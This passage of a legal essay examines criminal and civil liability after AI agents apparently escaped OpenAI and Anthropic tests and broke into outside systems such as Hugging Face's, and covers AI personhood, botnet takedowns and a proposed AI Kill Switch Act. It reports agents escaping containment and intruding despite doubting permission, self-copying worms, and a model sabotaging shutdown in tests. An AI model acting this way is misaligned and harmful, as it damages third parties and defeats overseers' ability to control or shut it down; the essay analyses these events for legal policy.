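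The agents also obtained information, as § 1030(a)(2) requires. Whether they caused damage is more open to argument. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) suggests that the lack of real damage helps OpenAI, in contrast to the Morris worm, which brought down part of the early internet. But "damage" in the CFAA includes any impairment to the integrity of a system. The agents secretly installed their control program and altered a private code repository, although the change never reached Hugging Face's live software. A prosecutor could reasonably call both acts damage.

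To prove a felony, the prosecutor could rely on damage to ten or more computers. OpenAI's lawyers might reply that a "worker" is not necessarily a computer, since several can run on one machine. The prosecutor could avoid that dispute by proving $5,000 of loss instead. After an intrusion on this scale, Hugging Face's investigation and repairs would probably cost more than that within days.

It is harder to say who accessed the servers. OpenAI both developed and used the models, so it could not attribute the access to a customer, as Perplexity did in its dispute with Amazon. OpenAI's agents sometimes reached Hugging Face through other companies' services, but a hacker who connects through someone else's computer still accesses the target.

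Causation also looks provable. The break-in would not have happened without the test, and OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks. An attack on an outside computer is a less surprising result of those tasks than of a request to collect prices, like the user's in Case 2.

The prosecution then fails on the mental state. Section 1030(a)(2) and clauses (B) and (C) of the damage provision all require intentional access, and clause (A) requires intent to cause damage. OpenAI calls its models' actions "unintended", but any defendant would say the same. Its message to Hugging Face on July 17 is better evidence. OpenAI wrote as a worried customer, asking whether its own data had leaked. It would have had little reason to ask its victim that if it was knowingly running the attack, unless the message was a pretense. The Department of Justice's policy on knowledge would also be an obstacle.

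Anthropic's incidents raise a different question about intent, because its staff wanted the models to break into something but thought the targets were simulated. In some of its tests, the prompt described everything around the models as a simulation. A configuration error let the models reach the real internet, and they treated real organizations' systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's staff meant their agents to break into the targets, while OpenAI's staff had not meant theirs to enter any outside system. If "intentionally" applied only to the access and not to the missing permission, Anthropic's staff could be in a slightly worse legal position than OpenAI's. That would be a perverse result, and federal prosecutors' policy should prevent it, since Anthropic's staff did not know that the targets were real.

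### The warnings before July 8

OpenAI's report contains evidence that some of its staff had seen a risk. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet when it should not have. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service that many tests shared. They shut down the service and blocked the flaws they had found. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

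Above the Law argued that the test did not have the hallmarks of criminal recklessness. It compared the test to a crash test, because developers routinely remove a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, and OpenAI had tried to keep the model contained. This is a good defense of removing the safeguards, but a weaker one of restarting the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of the company's own network.

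OpenAI has two answers. It had fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents got out through one it did not know about, so its staff had not simply ignored the danger. It also reports that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the agents' actions. A prosecutor might try to combine the two groups' knowledge, as the First Circuit allowed in *Bank of New England*, but would still have to show that someone consciously disregarded a serious risk.

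If recklessness about the entry were enough for a conviction, a jury could convict or acquit on these facts. Under the CFAA, a judge would probably not let the jury decide that question, because recklessness matters only if the entry was intentional.

### What the lawyers disagree about

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended the break-ins. He said an AI agent may do something intentionally, but that intent would be hard to attribute to the company. Leonard Bailey, who would not look to a CFAA charge under the present text, also told Johnson he doubted that a new text would necessarily help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. According to Techdirt, the general consensus is that there was probably no CFAA violation. That view also fits Sokhansanj's observation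 that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, is more open to the idea of a prosecution. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent escaped and did substantial damage, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

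Tucker does not report which statutes Zweiback had in mind. If he meant clause (B), as Cohen and colleagues do, the same objection about intentional access applies to his view. Prosecutors have discretion over which provable cases to bring, but they must still prove every element of the offense.

Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to have such a break-in could say it did not know what its models could do. That argument is weak against OpenAI over Hugging Face, because OpenAI's break-in was the first to become public. Anthropic's incidents do not show that it carried on after a public warning either, because it found them by reviewing old records.

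The argument is stronger for the Australian health website if OpenAI's agents entered it after July, because OpenAI knew by then that its models could escape a test and attack a third party. Even so, a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI intended this to happen again or knew about that particular website, and not just that it knew another attack was possible.

Paul Ohm's comparison of the agents to employees is the most damaging to OpenAI's public position. He told the Senate that if the agents are treated like employees, OpenAI's reports would amount to the "defendant's own confession of guilt". Raj and Bailey could agree without changing their view, because the reports do not show that any human employee intended the break-in.

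TechCrunch, quoted by Techdirt, also suggested a less flattering explanation for the lack of charges, which is that the Justice Department might have been keener to prosecute a Chinese developer than an American one. TechCrunch also thought that an attack on critical infrastructure would have made an easier case. Either circumstance might make a prosecutor more willing to try, and a more harmful attack would make damage easier to prove. But the prosecutor would still need a person who intended the entry.

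### Washington's response

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had already signed on June 2, directs the attorney general in section 4 to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to "illegally access or damage" computers they have no permission to use. The instruction expressly covers people who employ AI agents to take data unlawfully and then use it for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Section 4 also covers the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud but creates no new offences, according to a summary of the order (Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

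Cohen and colleagues warn that the order and the break-ins together may expose companies to criminal liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". This overstates what the order can do. A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first, but only Congress can change the elements of a federal crime. The order also applies to people who use AI "illegally", so a prosecutor still has to rely on the CFAA and meet its requirement of intent. The order's wording fits the person in Case 1, who releases an AI-driven worm, far better than a developer that loses control of a test.

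The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called the autonomous attacks "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in September. In answer to Senator Josh Hawley, he suggested that the bureau should concentrate on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added, correctly, that the government can't punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal then takes and changes. At Hugging Face, however, no criminal had taken OpenAI's models. Under the priorities Patel described, the FBI would be unlikely to pursue OpenAI.

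Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific. He said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law", without saying whether anyone had.

The FBI had not publicly announced an investigation by September 24, according to Tucker, and Mills reported on October 13 that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges. No charges appear to have been filed by early December in the United States, Australia or elsewhere. Federal prosecutors in the United States may still be considering a case, since their investigations are often secret and they generally have five years to bring charges. An Australian prosecutor would probably have similar trouble proving any offence that follows the Budapest Convention, because the treaty requires intent.

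Consumer protection law may be easier for the federal government to use. Some experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could investigate and fine developers by treating break-ins by their agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The commission could then examine whether a company had told its customers the truth about its safeguards, without having to show that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face.

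### California's civil suit

State officials have turned to civil law. A coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition accused OpenAI of having "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. That word would have to be used carefully in a criminal trial, because Smith and Parson released their programs to spread them, whereas OpenAI ran its model in an environment meant to contain it.

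California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. His two claims are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Press accounts do not list a claim under section 502 of the Penal Code, California's computer crime statute. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from risky practices.

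The wording of the complaint shows why these claims suit the facts better than a hacking charge would. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The first allegation concerns what OpenAI knew about how it developed its models, not whether it knew they would enter Hugging Face's servers. The second describes negligence. Even if Bonta proved both, he would not have proved intentional access under the CFAA.

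A public nuisance claim lets Bonta focus on the danger to everyone else. He argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On that theory, the Hugging Face attack is evidence of a continuing hazard, and Bonta can ask the court to address future tests as well as the last one.

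Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). Press accounts don't make clear what all of these incidents were, and some may have been far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. Still, a long record of escapes would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew its test environments were unreliable. Bonta says he does not yet have the full record and accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

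OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Its complaint about being singled out is fair, but it may help Bonta if the labs had identified the problem before the attack, because a risk the whole industry knew about is easier to call foreseeable.

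## Whether the AI itself could be charged

One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that it might not have permission, while OpenAI's staff apparently did not know the attack was happening. If a prosecutor could charge the agent instead of the company, the required mental state might become the easiest part of the case to prove.

### "Legal or other entity"

The CFAA's offences apply to "whoever" commits them. Under a general federal rule, which a trial court quoted in an early ruling in *United States v. Middleton*, "whoever" and "person" include companies, partnerships and similar bodies unless the context indicates otherwise. The CFAA also has its own definition of "person", which the official text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* gives as including individuals, firms, corporations, educational and financial institutions, governmental entities and any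 "legal or other entity".

The argument for including an AI system relies on the words "or other". If "legal entity" already covers everything with legal status, "other" should cover some entities that lack it. The wording also used to be narrower. In Justia's *1997 US Code* (1997), the extortion offence has a similar list of possible victims that ends with "other legal entity". Congress replaced that list with the present definition in 2001, and a prosecutor could argue that it broadened the ending on purpose.

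The list much more likely covers only things the law already recognizes. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind, and everything else on this list is a human being or an organization through which human beings act. "Other entity" has a use even if it excludes AI, since it can cover an informal, unregistered hacking group. The list also began as a list of extortion victims and was probably meant to protect universities and banks, so it would be an odd place for Congress to create a new class of criminal defendant.

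Other parts of the Act don't fit an AI defendant either. Section 1030(g) lets any "person" who suffers damage or loss sue the violator, so an AI system that counted as a person could sue someone for corrupting its files. A convicted person must also forfeit any interest in personal property used to commit the crime. Under present law, as Mukherjee and Chang point out, an AI system is itself property, so it seems more like something a defendant would forfeit than a defendant.

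Mukherjee and Chang also cite *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in which a federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law. That decision depended on the word "individual", which is narrower than "person", so it doesn't settle the question under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit came closer to settling it in *Amazon v. Perplexity* when it called an AI assistant a tool and not a person. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI personhood. These don't control the meaning of a federal law, but they would be a serious obstacle to a state prosecution in those states.

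### Hallevy's case for direct liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy thinks the law should treat AI systems as possible offenders. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, call him perhaps the best-known defender of the idea. Hallevy argued in 2010 that a crime consists of external and internal elements, and that anything that satisfies them all can be guilty, whether human, company or AI.

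The external element is fairly easy to meet, because an AI agent can send the command that breaks into a server. For the internal element, Hallevy uses a functional test that doesn't require feelings or a conscience. An AI has knowledge if it takes in and processes information about the facts, and it has a purpose if it has a goal and acts to achieve it.

The agent in Case 2, which has a lawful task and breaks into a supplier's server, could meet this test. Suppose it finds the prices behind a login page, records that it has no account, and exploits a flaw to get past the page. It has then registered that it lacks permission and broken in anyway. Its log might even be clearer than the evidence against a human hacker. However, *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warns that a model's account of how it reached a result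 is not necessarily reliable.

Hallevy's argument is weaker where it assumes that meeting the elements of a crime is enough for guilt. A six-year-old may knowingly take someone else's phone but is too young to be guilty of theft. Hallevy could answer that the law makes an exception for children and has none for AI. But the exception exists because young children can't yet take responsibility for what they do, and critics of his view say the same about machines.

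Ying Hu, another legal scholar, proposes a narrower rule in a 2019 article that Abbott and Sarch discuss. She would consider criminal liability only for a robot that can make significant moral decisions, can communicate them to people, and has permission to act without immediate supervision. The Morris worm acted without supervision but made no moral decisions. A modern agent that refuses one hacking request, explains why, and then carries out another comes much closer to meeting these conditions. However, a worm that escaped from a test might fail the last condition because nobody permitted it to act.

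### What punishing an AI could achieve

Abbott and Sarch open with an art project called Random Darknet Shopper. Its creators gave a program $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace, and it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases but later returned everything except the drugs. The authorities could have prosecuted the people who supplied the money or hosted the exhibition.

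Abbott and Sarch think almost all AI crimes can be traced to a responsible person, and they call the rest "Hard AI Crime." For example, two expert programmers might separately write code for a self-driving car. Their code interacts in a way neither could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts deliberately hitting people in striped shirts. Neither programmer is guilty of anything. A case can also be hard because too many people contributed to the system, or because several people made mistakes too small to punish. Case 4, in which a copy that no one operates makes further copies, could be hard for any of these reasons.

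Abbott and Sarch then ask whether punishing the AI would do any good. The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that punishment can't deter machines, because deterrence requires an agent to recognize that it resembles the one who was punished. Abbott and Sarch accept that the AI of 2019 probably would not respond to punishment. But destroying an AI deprives its owner of a valuable product, so the threat could make developers, owners and users more careful.

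That is a reasonable argument for Case 3, where a developer loses control of a model that was expensive to train. It fails in Case 4, where the copy runs on strangers' computers and earns nobody any money. Nobody loses anything if that copy is destroyed, so the threat of destroying it deters no one. Case 4 is also the case where a human defendant is hardest to find.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more optimistic about deterring the AI itself. They argue that agents already adapt their plans to drawbacks and obstacles, and would treat a legal penalty as another drawback. They have built a simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal incentives change. But a model that responds to penalties in a simulation may not respond to them in the middle of a real task. The agent at Hugging Face went ahead despite its doubts about permission,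 but it faced no penalty itself, so its behaviour is weak evidence either way.

Punishing an AI might also matter to its victims. Abbott and Sarch cite Christina Mulligan's argument that people harmed by robots may need a kind of revenge against the robot. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) warn in *Till I can get my satisfaction* of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI fails to meet public expectations. A hospital whose records an AI has wrecked may well want more than the cost of repairs. But it is hard to know how much deleting a program would satisfy anyone, particularly if identical programs are still running.

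Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is a coherent idea. The law could attribute a human's mental state to the AI, use strict liability offences that require no mental state, or develop a test for the AI's own mental state. Only the third option would help with an AI that copies itself unasked. The first fails in the hard cases because there is no guilty human whose intent the law could attribute to the AI, and the second fails because every CFAA offence requires some mental state.

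They still reject the idea, because punishing machines could confuse people about what criminal guilt means, hurt innocent owners and users, and encourage claims that AI systems should have rights as well as duties. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with broader civil liability. This is persuasive, since most of the benefits they identify depend on changing how people behave, and the law can put pressure on people directly.

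### Blame, penalties and the people behind the AI

A conviction expresses blame, and many critics doubt that a machine can deserve it. The usual reply is that courts convict companies, which have no conscience either. Abbott and Sarch add that legal guilt need not match moral guilt, and that a company's defective procedures can cause serious harm that no one can trace to a single employee.

The comparison with companies shows that a defendant need not be conscious. It is less helpful on intent, because American courts usually attribute the intent of employees to the company. In Case 3 no employee is guilty, so a court would need something like Hallevy's functional test to convict the model.

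The available penalties are also a poor fit. Section 1030 provides for fines, imprisonment and forfeiture. Hallevy would substitute deletion for the death penalty, and a period out of use for imprisonment. Deletion stops the copy, but a model that a court switches off for five years can restart unchanged, so the sentence protects the public for that time without making the model behave any better afterwards.

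Fining an AI system is no easier, because it owns nothing. Random Darknet Shopper had a weekly budget, but the money came from its creators, so taking it would have punished them. A company can't go to prison either, but it has its own assets and managers who want to keep them. The Law Commission mentions the difficulty of letting an AI hold funds as one reason against giving it legal personality, the status that allows something to own property, make contracts and answer in court.

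The commission's other objection is that developers could use an AI with legal personality as a "liability shield". A developer might create a legally separate agent with no money, use it for risky work and blame it when something went wrong. Yet the commission also lists much the same effect as a reason in favour of legal personality, because separating developers from liability could encourage innovation.

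Arbel and colleagues reply that the law can hold both responsible. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree, it would be perverse to let courts punish only Wal-Mart, and they think the same will be true of AI agents and their owners. Recognizing the AI as an offender could also expose more people to prosecution. Aiding and conspiracy charges now fail partly because an AI cannot legally be the other criminal. If it could, a user who agreed with an agent to commit a small fraud might become liable for a foreseeable break-in the agent committed along the way, at least where courts still apply the rule from *Luparello*. The user in Case 2 would still not be liable, because they asked only for something lawful.

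Legal personality by itself doesn't require a mind. The Law Commission notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have had forms of it, though the purpose was to protect them, not to make them open to prosecution. For AI, the commission reports that theorists have suggested thresholds based on autonomy, awareness and intentionality, which would exclude a spam filter but might include an agent. The commission made no proposal and doubted that any system was yet advanced enough. That was in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, and a lack of autonomy is now a weaker reason to put off the question.

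### Which of a thousand copies?

Suppose Congress amended the CFAA to make AI systems liable. An agent that a small company once used to organize its backups has made a thousand copies of itself on other people's computers. Nine hundred are identical, and the other hundred have rewritten parts of their software or replaced the model they run on. One of the thousand copies breaks into a hospital's computer system and deletes its appointment records.

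If one of 1,000 copies of an AI system attacked a hospital, the prosecutor could charge only that copy. This fits the ordinary rule that defendants answer for their own acts, and the copy's log may show what it knew. But the copy may have shut itself down an hour after the attack, and if it hasn't, deleting it would still leave the other 999. Convicting them too would punish them for something they did not do.

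The prosecutor could instead treat the model as the defendant, on the theory that every copy with the same weights is the same offender. That would be far too broad if the weights were public, because people elsewhere might be using the same model lawfully. It could also miss the real offender. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Claude broke into a server and installed Qwen, which has different weights.

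A third possibility is to charge the whole family of copies as a single body, like a company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) has useful terms for this. It calls an agent created by another agent a "replicant", and an agent together with all those acting under authority derived from it a "collection". It also notes that agents can now create replicants without registration or any record of their legal authority. But a collection depends on authority, and the small company authorized its agent only to organize backups. After several generations of unauthorized copying, it is unclear what authority the copies could have derived from anyone.

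Arbel and colleagues would look at the goals of AI copies to decide whether they count as one agent or several. They compare the copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a case where the authorities always blame Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on. On their view, the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and one in the second.

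Deleting one of the thousand copies would therefore rarely deter the rest. If they all want the same thing and don't mind which of them achieves it, losing one copy matters little to them. If each cares only about its own success, the deletion matters to the others only as a warning of what could happen to them, and the court would also have to be sure it had deleted the right copy.

Experiments offer some evidence about how models regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after a prompt told them that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about the survival of their copies. That may be right, but the prompt's more dramatic description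 of the shutdown could also explain the change. A court would need much better evidence before treating a thousand copies of a model as one defendant.

Even deciding which copy acted could be difficult. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. The FBI would first have to connect the AI's actions to a human being, which Arbel and colleagues call the "thin" identity problem. They consider the "thick" problem, separating the AI agents from one another according to their goals, much harder.

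A civil court can sometimes decide a case without identifying who was responsible. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not establish which of two identical twins was the father, and the judge ordered both to pay child support. A criminal court could not convict both twins of a burglary that only one had committed, unless the other had helped. The same would apply to two identical copies of an AI if the hospital's records showed that one of them had broken in but not which one.

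The Law Commission says that AI systems with legal personality would need some form of identification, just as people have names and birth dates and companies have a public register. Arbel and colleagues propose a detailed version, the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable people own. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognize its contracts and payments only if they carried that certificate. A victim could then trace an A-corp's actions to its owners. The A-corp would also have money to lose, so its AI managers would have a reason to keep badly behaved copies away from the certificate.

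This could work well for an agent that does business for a known owner, such as the one in Case 2. It depends on the AI needing property that only an A-corp can lawfully hold, especially computing power. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough and suggest requiring it for access to American markets and computing services. But Guan and colleagues' worm got its computing power by capturing other people's machines. A copy that does the same in Case 4 does not need to register and owns nothing that a court could take.

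## Removing copies when no one can be charged

The FBI has removed malicious code from thousands of victims' computers without first putting anyone on trial. It used search warrants and civil court orders, which can help a hospital with an unwanted AI on its servers more than a conviction years later would. But these powers usually depend on someone having committed a crime, and there may be no crime when an AI copies itself without being told to.

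### Coreflood, Emotet and PlugX

Coreflood was a botnet that recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. By April 2011 it had been running for nearly a decade and had infected more than two million computers, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. The department sued 13 unnamed "John Doe" defendants, and agents used warrants to seize five control servers and 29 domain names.

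Infected computers regularly checked those servers for instructions. A federal court in Connecticut let the government run a substitute server that sent them a command to stop Coreflood. The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. Within ten days, requests from infected American machines had fallen by nearly 90%, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). They also fell by more than 75% abroad, where the server did not send the command, so the command probably explains only part of the drop. Coreflood could no longer update itself in either place, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up.

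The Justice Department planned to uninstall Coreflood only from the computers of owners who gave written consent. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the FBI had cleaned about 19,000 PCs by June.

Emotet spread mainly through spam email and installed other malware on the computers it infected. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They found about 1.6 million infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. A foreign police force then replaced a file on one of the servers, and infected computers downloaded the new file as a routine update. The new file changed the malware's encryption keys and its list of servers, so Emotet's operators could no longer reach the malware.

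About 2,000 American computers had received the file by February 19, according to Newman's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). Newman, an FBI agent, was applying for a fourth warrant to reach thousands more. The file cut computers off from the botnet but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

PlugX is the closest of the three to a self-copying AI, because the version that police removed was a worm that copied itself onto USB drives and from there onto other computers. The FBI attributes it to Mustang Panda, a group of hackers paid by the Chinese government. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the IP address that the worm contacted for instructions. Months later, according to SecurityWeek, machines at 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses were still contacting that address every day, although the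 operators had lost control of the worm.

The worm had a built-in command to delete itself. Working with French police, the FBI sent that command to infected American machines under nine successive warrants, the last expiring on January 3, 2025. The Justice Department reported that the operation cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks. Other countries decided whether to clean the machines on their territory.

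### What a warrant requires

A federal judge could ordinarily authorize a search only within the judge's own district, which made warrants impractical against a botnet spread across the country. Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 1, 2016, lets a judge in a district connected with the crime authorize remote searches outside that district in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location. The second is when the investigation concerns a violation of § 1030(a)(5), the CFAA's damage provision, and the computers "have been damaged without authorization and are located in five or more districts", as quoted in the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth PlugX warrant.

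The rule settles which judge can issue the warrant, but the government still needs probable cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* explains that this means a "fair probability", which need not mean more likely than not. Apart from warrants to find a person, Rule 41(c) allows a search for evidence of a crime, for contraband and other illegally possessed items, or for property used or meant for use in a crime. It does not require a named suspect. On the Emotet form, Newman ticked the boxes for all three and identified the target only as computers infected with the malware.

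In the PlugX case, the FBI described the worm as evidence and an instrument of intentional damage under clause (A), and treated deleting it as a way of seizing it. This is odd, since police normally keep the evidence they seize. Judges still approved the operation nine times. They heard only the government's side, because the FBI applied in secret and planned to notify the owners afterwards. The warrants are therefore better evidence of current practice than of what an appeals court would allow.

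### What an injunction requires

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1345, the attorney general can ask a civil court to stop certain ongoing crimes. The court may take whatever action is warranted "to prevent a continuing and substantial injury", which is broad enough to cover the stop command sent to Coreflood. But the statute applies only if "a person" is violating, or about to violate, one of the listed laws. Most of these concern fraud, and the CFAA is not among them.

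In the Coreflood case, the government therefore relied on wire fraud and bank fraud, along with a similar statute on illegal wiretapping, 18 U.S.C. § 2521. It used the same two statutes in 2017 against Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam and stole passwords. The Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2017) argued that the government did not have to prove irreparable harm, as someone seeking an injunction normally must. It acknowledged that courts disagree about whether the government needs to show only probable cause of a violation or that a violation is more likely than not.

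Wire fraud requires intent to defraud. An AI that installs itself on a university's servers and uses their processors may not be deceiving anyone. Even if it tricks an employee into revealing a password, the government would have to find a person who intended the fraud.

In 2015 the Obama administration asked Congress to allow injunctions against hacking that affects 100 or more computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Obama Administration Proposes Giving Courts More Power to Issue Botnet Injunctions*. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Recommendation 4.5.3* (2022) also proposed extending § 1345 to botnets. Its draft would add an item to the section's list, which would help against a criminal whose botnet damages computers without defrauding anyone. It would not help against an AI that nobody told to spread, because the list begins "If a person is".

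### Is there a crime to investigate?

Suppose the model in Case 3 escapes from its developer's test and copies itself to 400 computers in twelve districts. On Monday a hospital and several universities report strange software on their servers, and the FBI does not know where it came from. A judge would very likely find probable cause of a crime, because people are behind most break-ins and the government has to show only a fair probability. Investigators at Hugging Face could likewise have suspected a human attacker in the days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own models.

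On Thursday the developer calls the FBI and hands over its logs. They show that the staff had sealed the test environment and tried to stop the model once they noticed it had escaped. It now seems that no one had the intent that § 1030(a)(5) requires. The FBI should still check the developer's account, since an employee might have let the model out on purpose. But if the logs prove accurate, that suspicion becomes hard to support.

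This matters because removing code can take months. Each PlugX warrant lasted about two weeks, and the FBI needed fresh probable cause for every one. In Case 3, the first warrant might be easy to get and the third very doubtful, even though the same AI was still running on the same hospital's servers.

The government could argue that Rule 41(b)(6) requires only "an investigation of a violation", and that investigators often don't know at first whether anyone has broken the law. This is a good argument for letting one judge handle the case, but the government would still need probable cause to believe that the software is evidence of a crime or otherwise fits Rule 41(c). The same requirement applies to a warrant under the part of the rule on concealed computers, even though that part does not name a particular offence.

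In Case 4, where a copy that no one operates makes further copies, the answer depends on how the copying began. If someone deliberately released the first copy to break into other people's computers, that person committed a crime, and the later copies are evidence of it. The PlugX case supports this view, since the FBI got warrants even after the worm's operators had lost control of it. If the copying began with an agent doing lawful work, there may never have been a crime.

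The FBI may therefore find it easier to get a warrant if it never learns how the copying began. A judge who knows only that hundreds of computers are infected can reasonably suspect a human offender, but has less reason to after seeing the harmless prompt that started the copying.

A criminal might also take over copies that nobody controls. Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX* describes the PlugX botnet as "dead" but warns that anyone who gained control of its server's address could have used the botnet for new attacks. If someone took over abandoned AI copies this way, the police would have a crime to investigate, at least on the machines that person used.

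Even with a warrant, police need a way to reach the copies. PlugX and Emotet took instructions from servers that police could use. Kelihos was harder because infected computers passed instructions to one another, so the FBI planned to join that exchange and direct the computers to its own server. Guan and colleagues' AI-driven worm had no single point of control and could rewrite its own code, so there might not be a delete command that worked on every copy. The FBI might have to break into each computer separately, and it could not reach copies on disconnected machines. Sekoia had the same problem with disconnected machines when dealing with PlugX, according to Tech News's Newsletter.

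### Removing a copy without proving a crime

The owner of an infected computer can delete an AI from it without a warrant, or let the FBI do so. In the Coreflood case, the Justice Department told the court that it did not need judicial authorization if it had written consent. Consent would work equally well if no one had committed a crime, and it is the best option for a hospital that knows its computers are infected.

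This approach is less useful for stopping a fast-moving outbreak. The FBI first has to find the owners, and in the Coreflood case it could identify only some of them from public records. It asked internet providers to pass notices to the rest. An AI system that spreads as fast as the one in Air and colleagues' longest test could reach other countries before many owners knew their computers were infected.

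The Constitution allows some searches that are not tied to a crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that housing inspectors generally need a warrant, but that a judge can issue one under reasonable standards for inspecting an area, without evidence of a violation in a particular home. Rule 41 does not provide for a warrant to delete software when there is no crime, but Congress could try to create one similar to the warrant in *Camara* for removing dangerous software. An order to delete something from a computer is more intrusive than an inspection, however.

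### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed an emergency power that would not require an offence. They unveiled their bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

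Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary of homeland security could order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". The secretary would not have to show that anyone intended the incident. It could be:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
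- the model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system; or
- a loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

One example of a loss of control is a model gaining access to its own weights without authorization. A model with secret weights normally has to obtain them before it can copy itself elsewhere, so an order at that point might prevent the first outside copy. But companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident, which could be far too late.

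The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not pause the order. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which could help investigators determine whether anyone had committed a crime.

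The bill fits Case 3 less well than its timing suggests, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ends when a model leaves the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The developer could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. Congress could easily fix this by stating that an escape from a test counts as an incident.

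The bill might not cover an unreleased model either. It applies to companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which may leave out research models like the one in the Hugging Face attack. The secretary could revise the definitions, but only by making a new rule.

If the bill had applied, a shutdown order could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were still running on OpenAI's computers. Such an order would not stop a complete copy running on someone else's computer, because the secretary can give orders only to the company, and a copy with its own weights and processor would keep running after the company switched off the model in its data center. The bill does not authorize anyone to delete a copy from a third party's computer.

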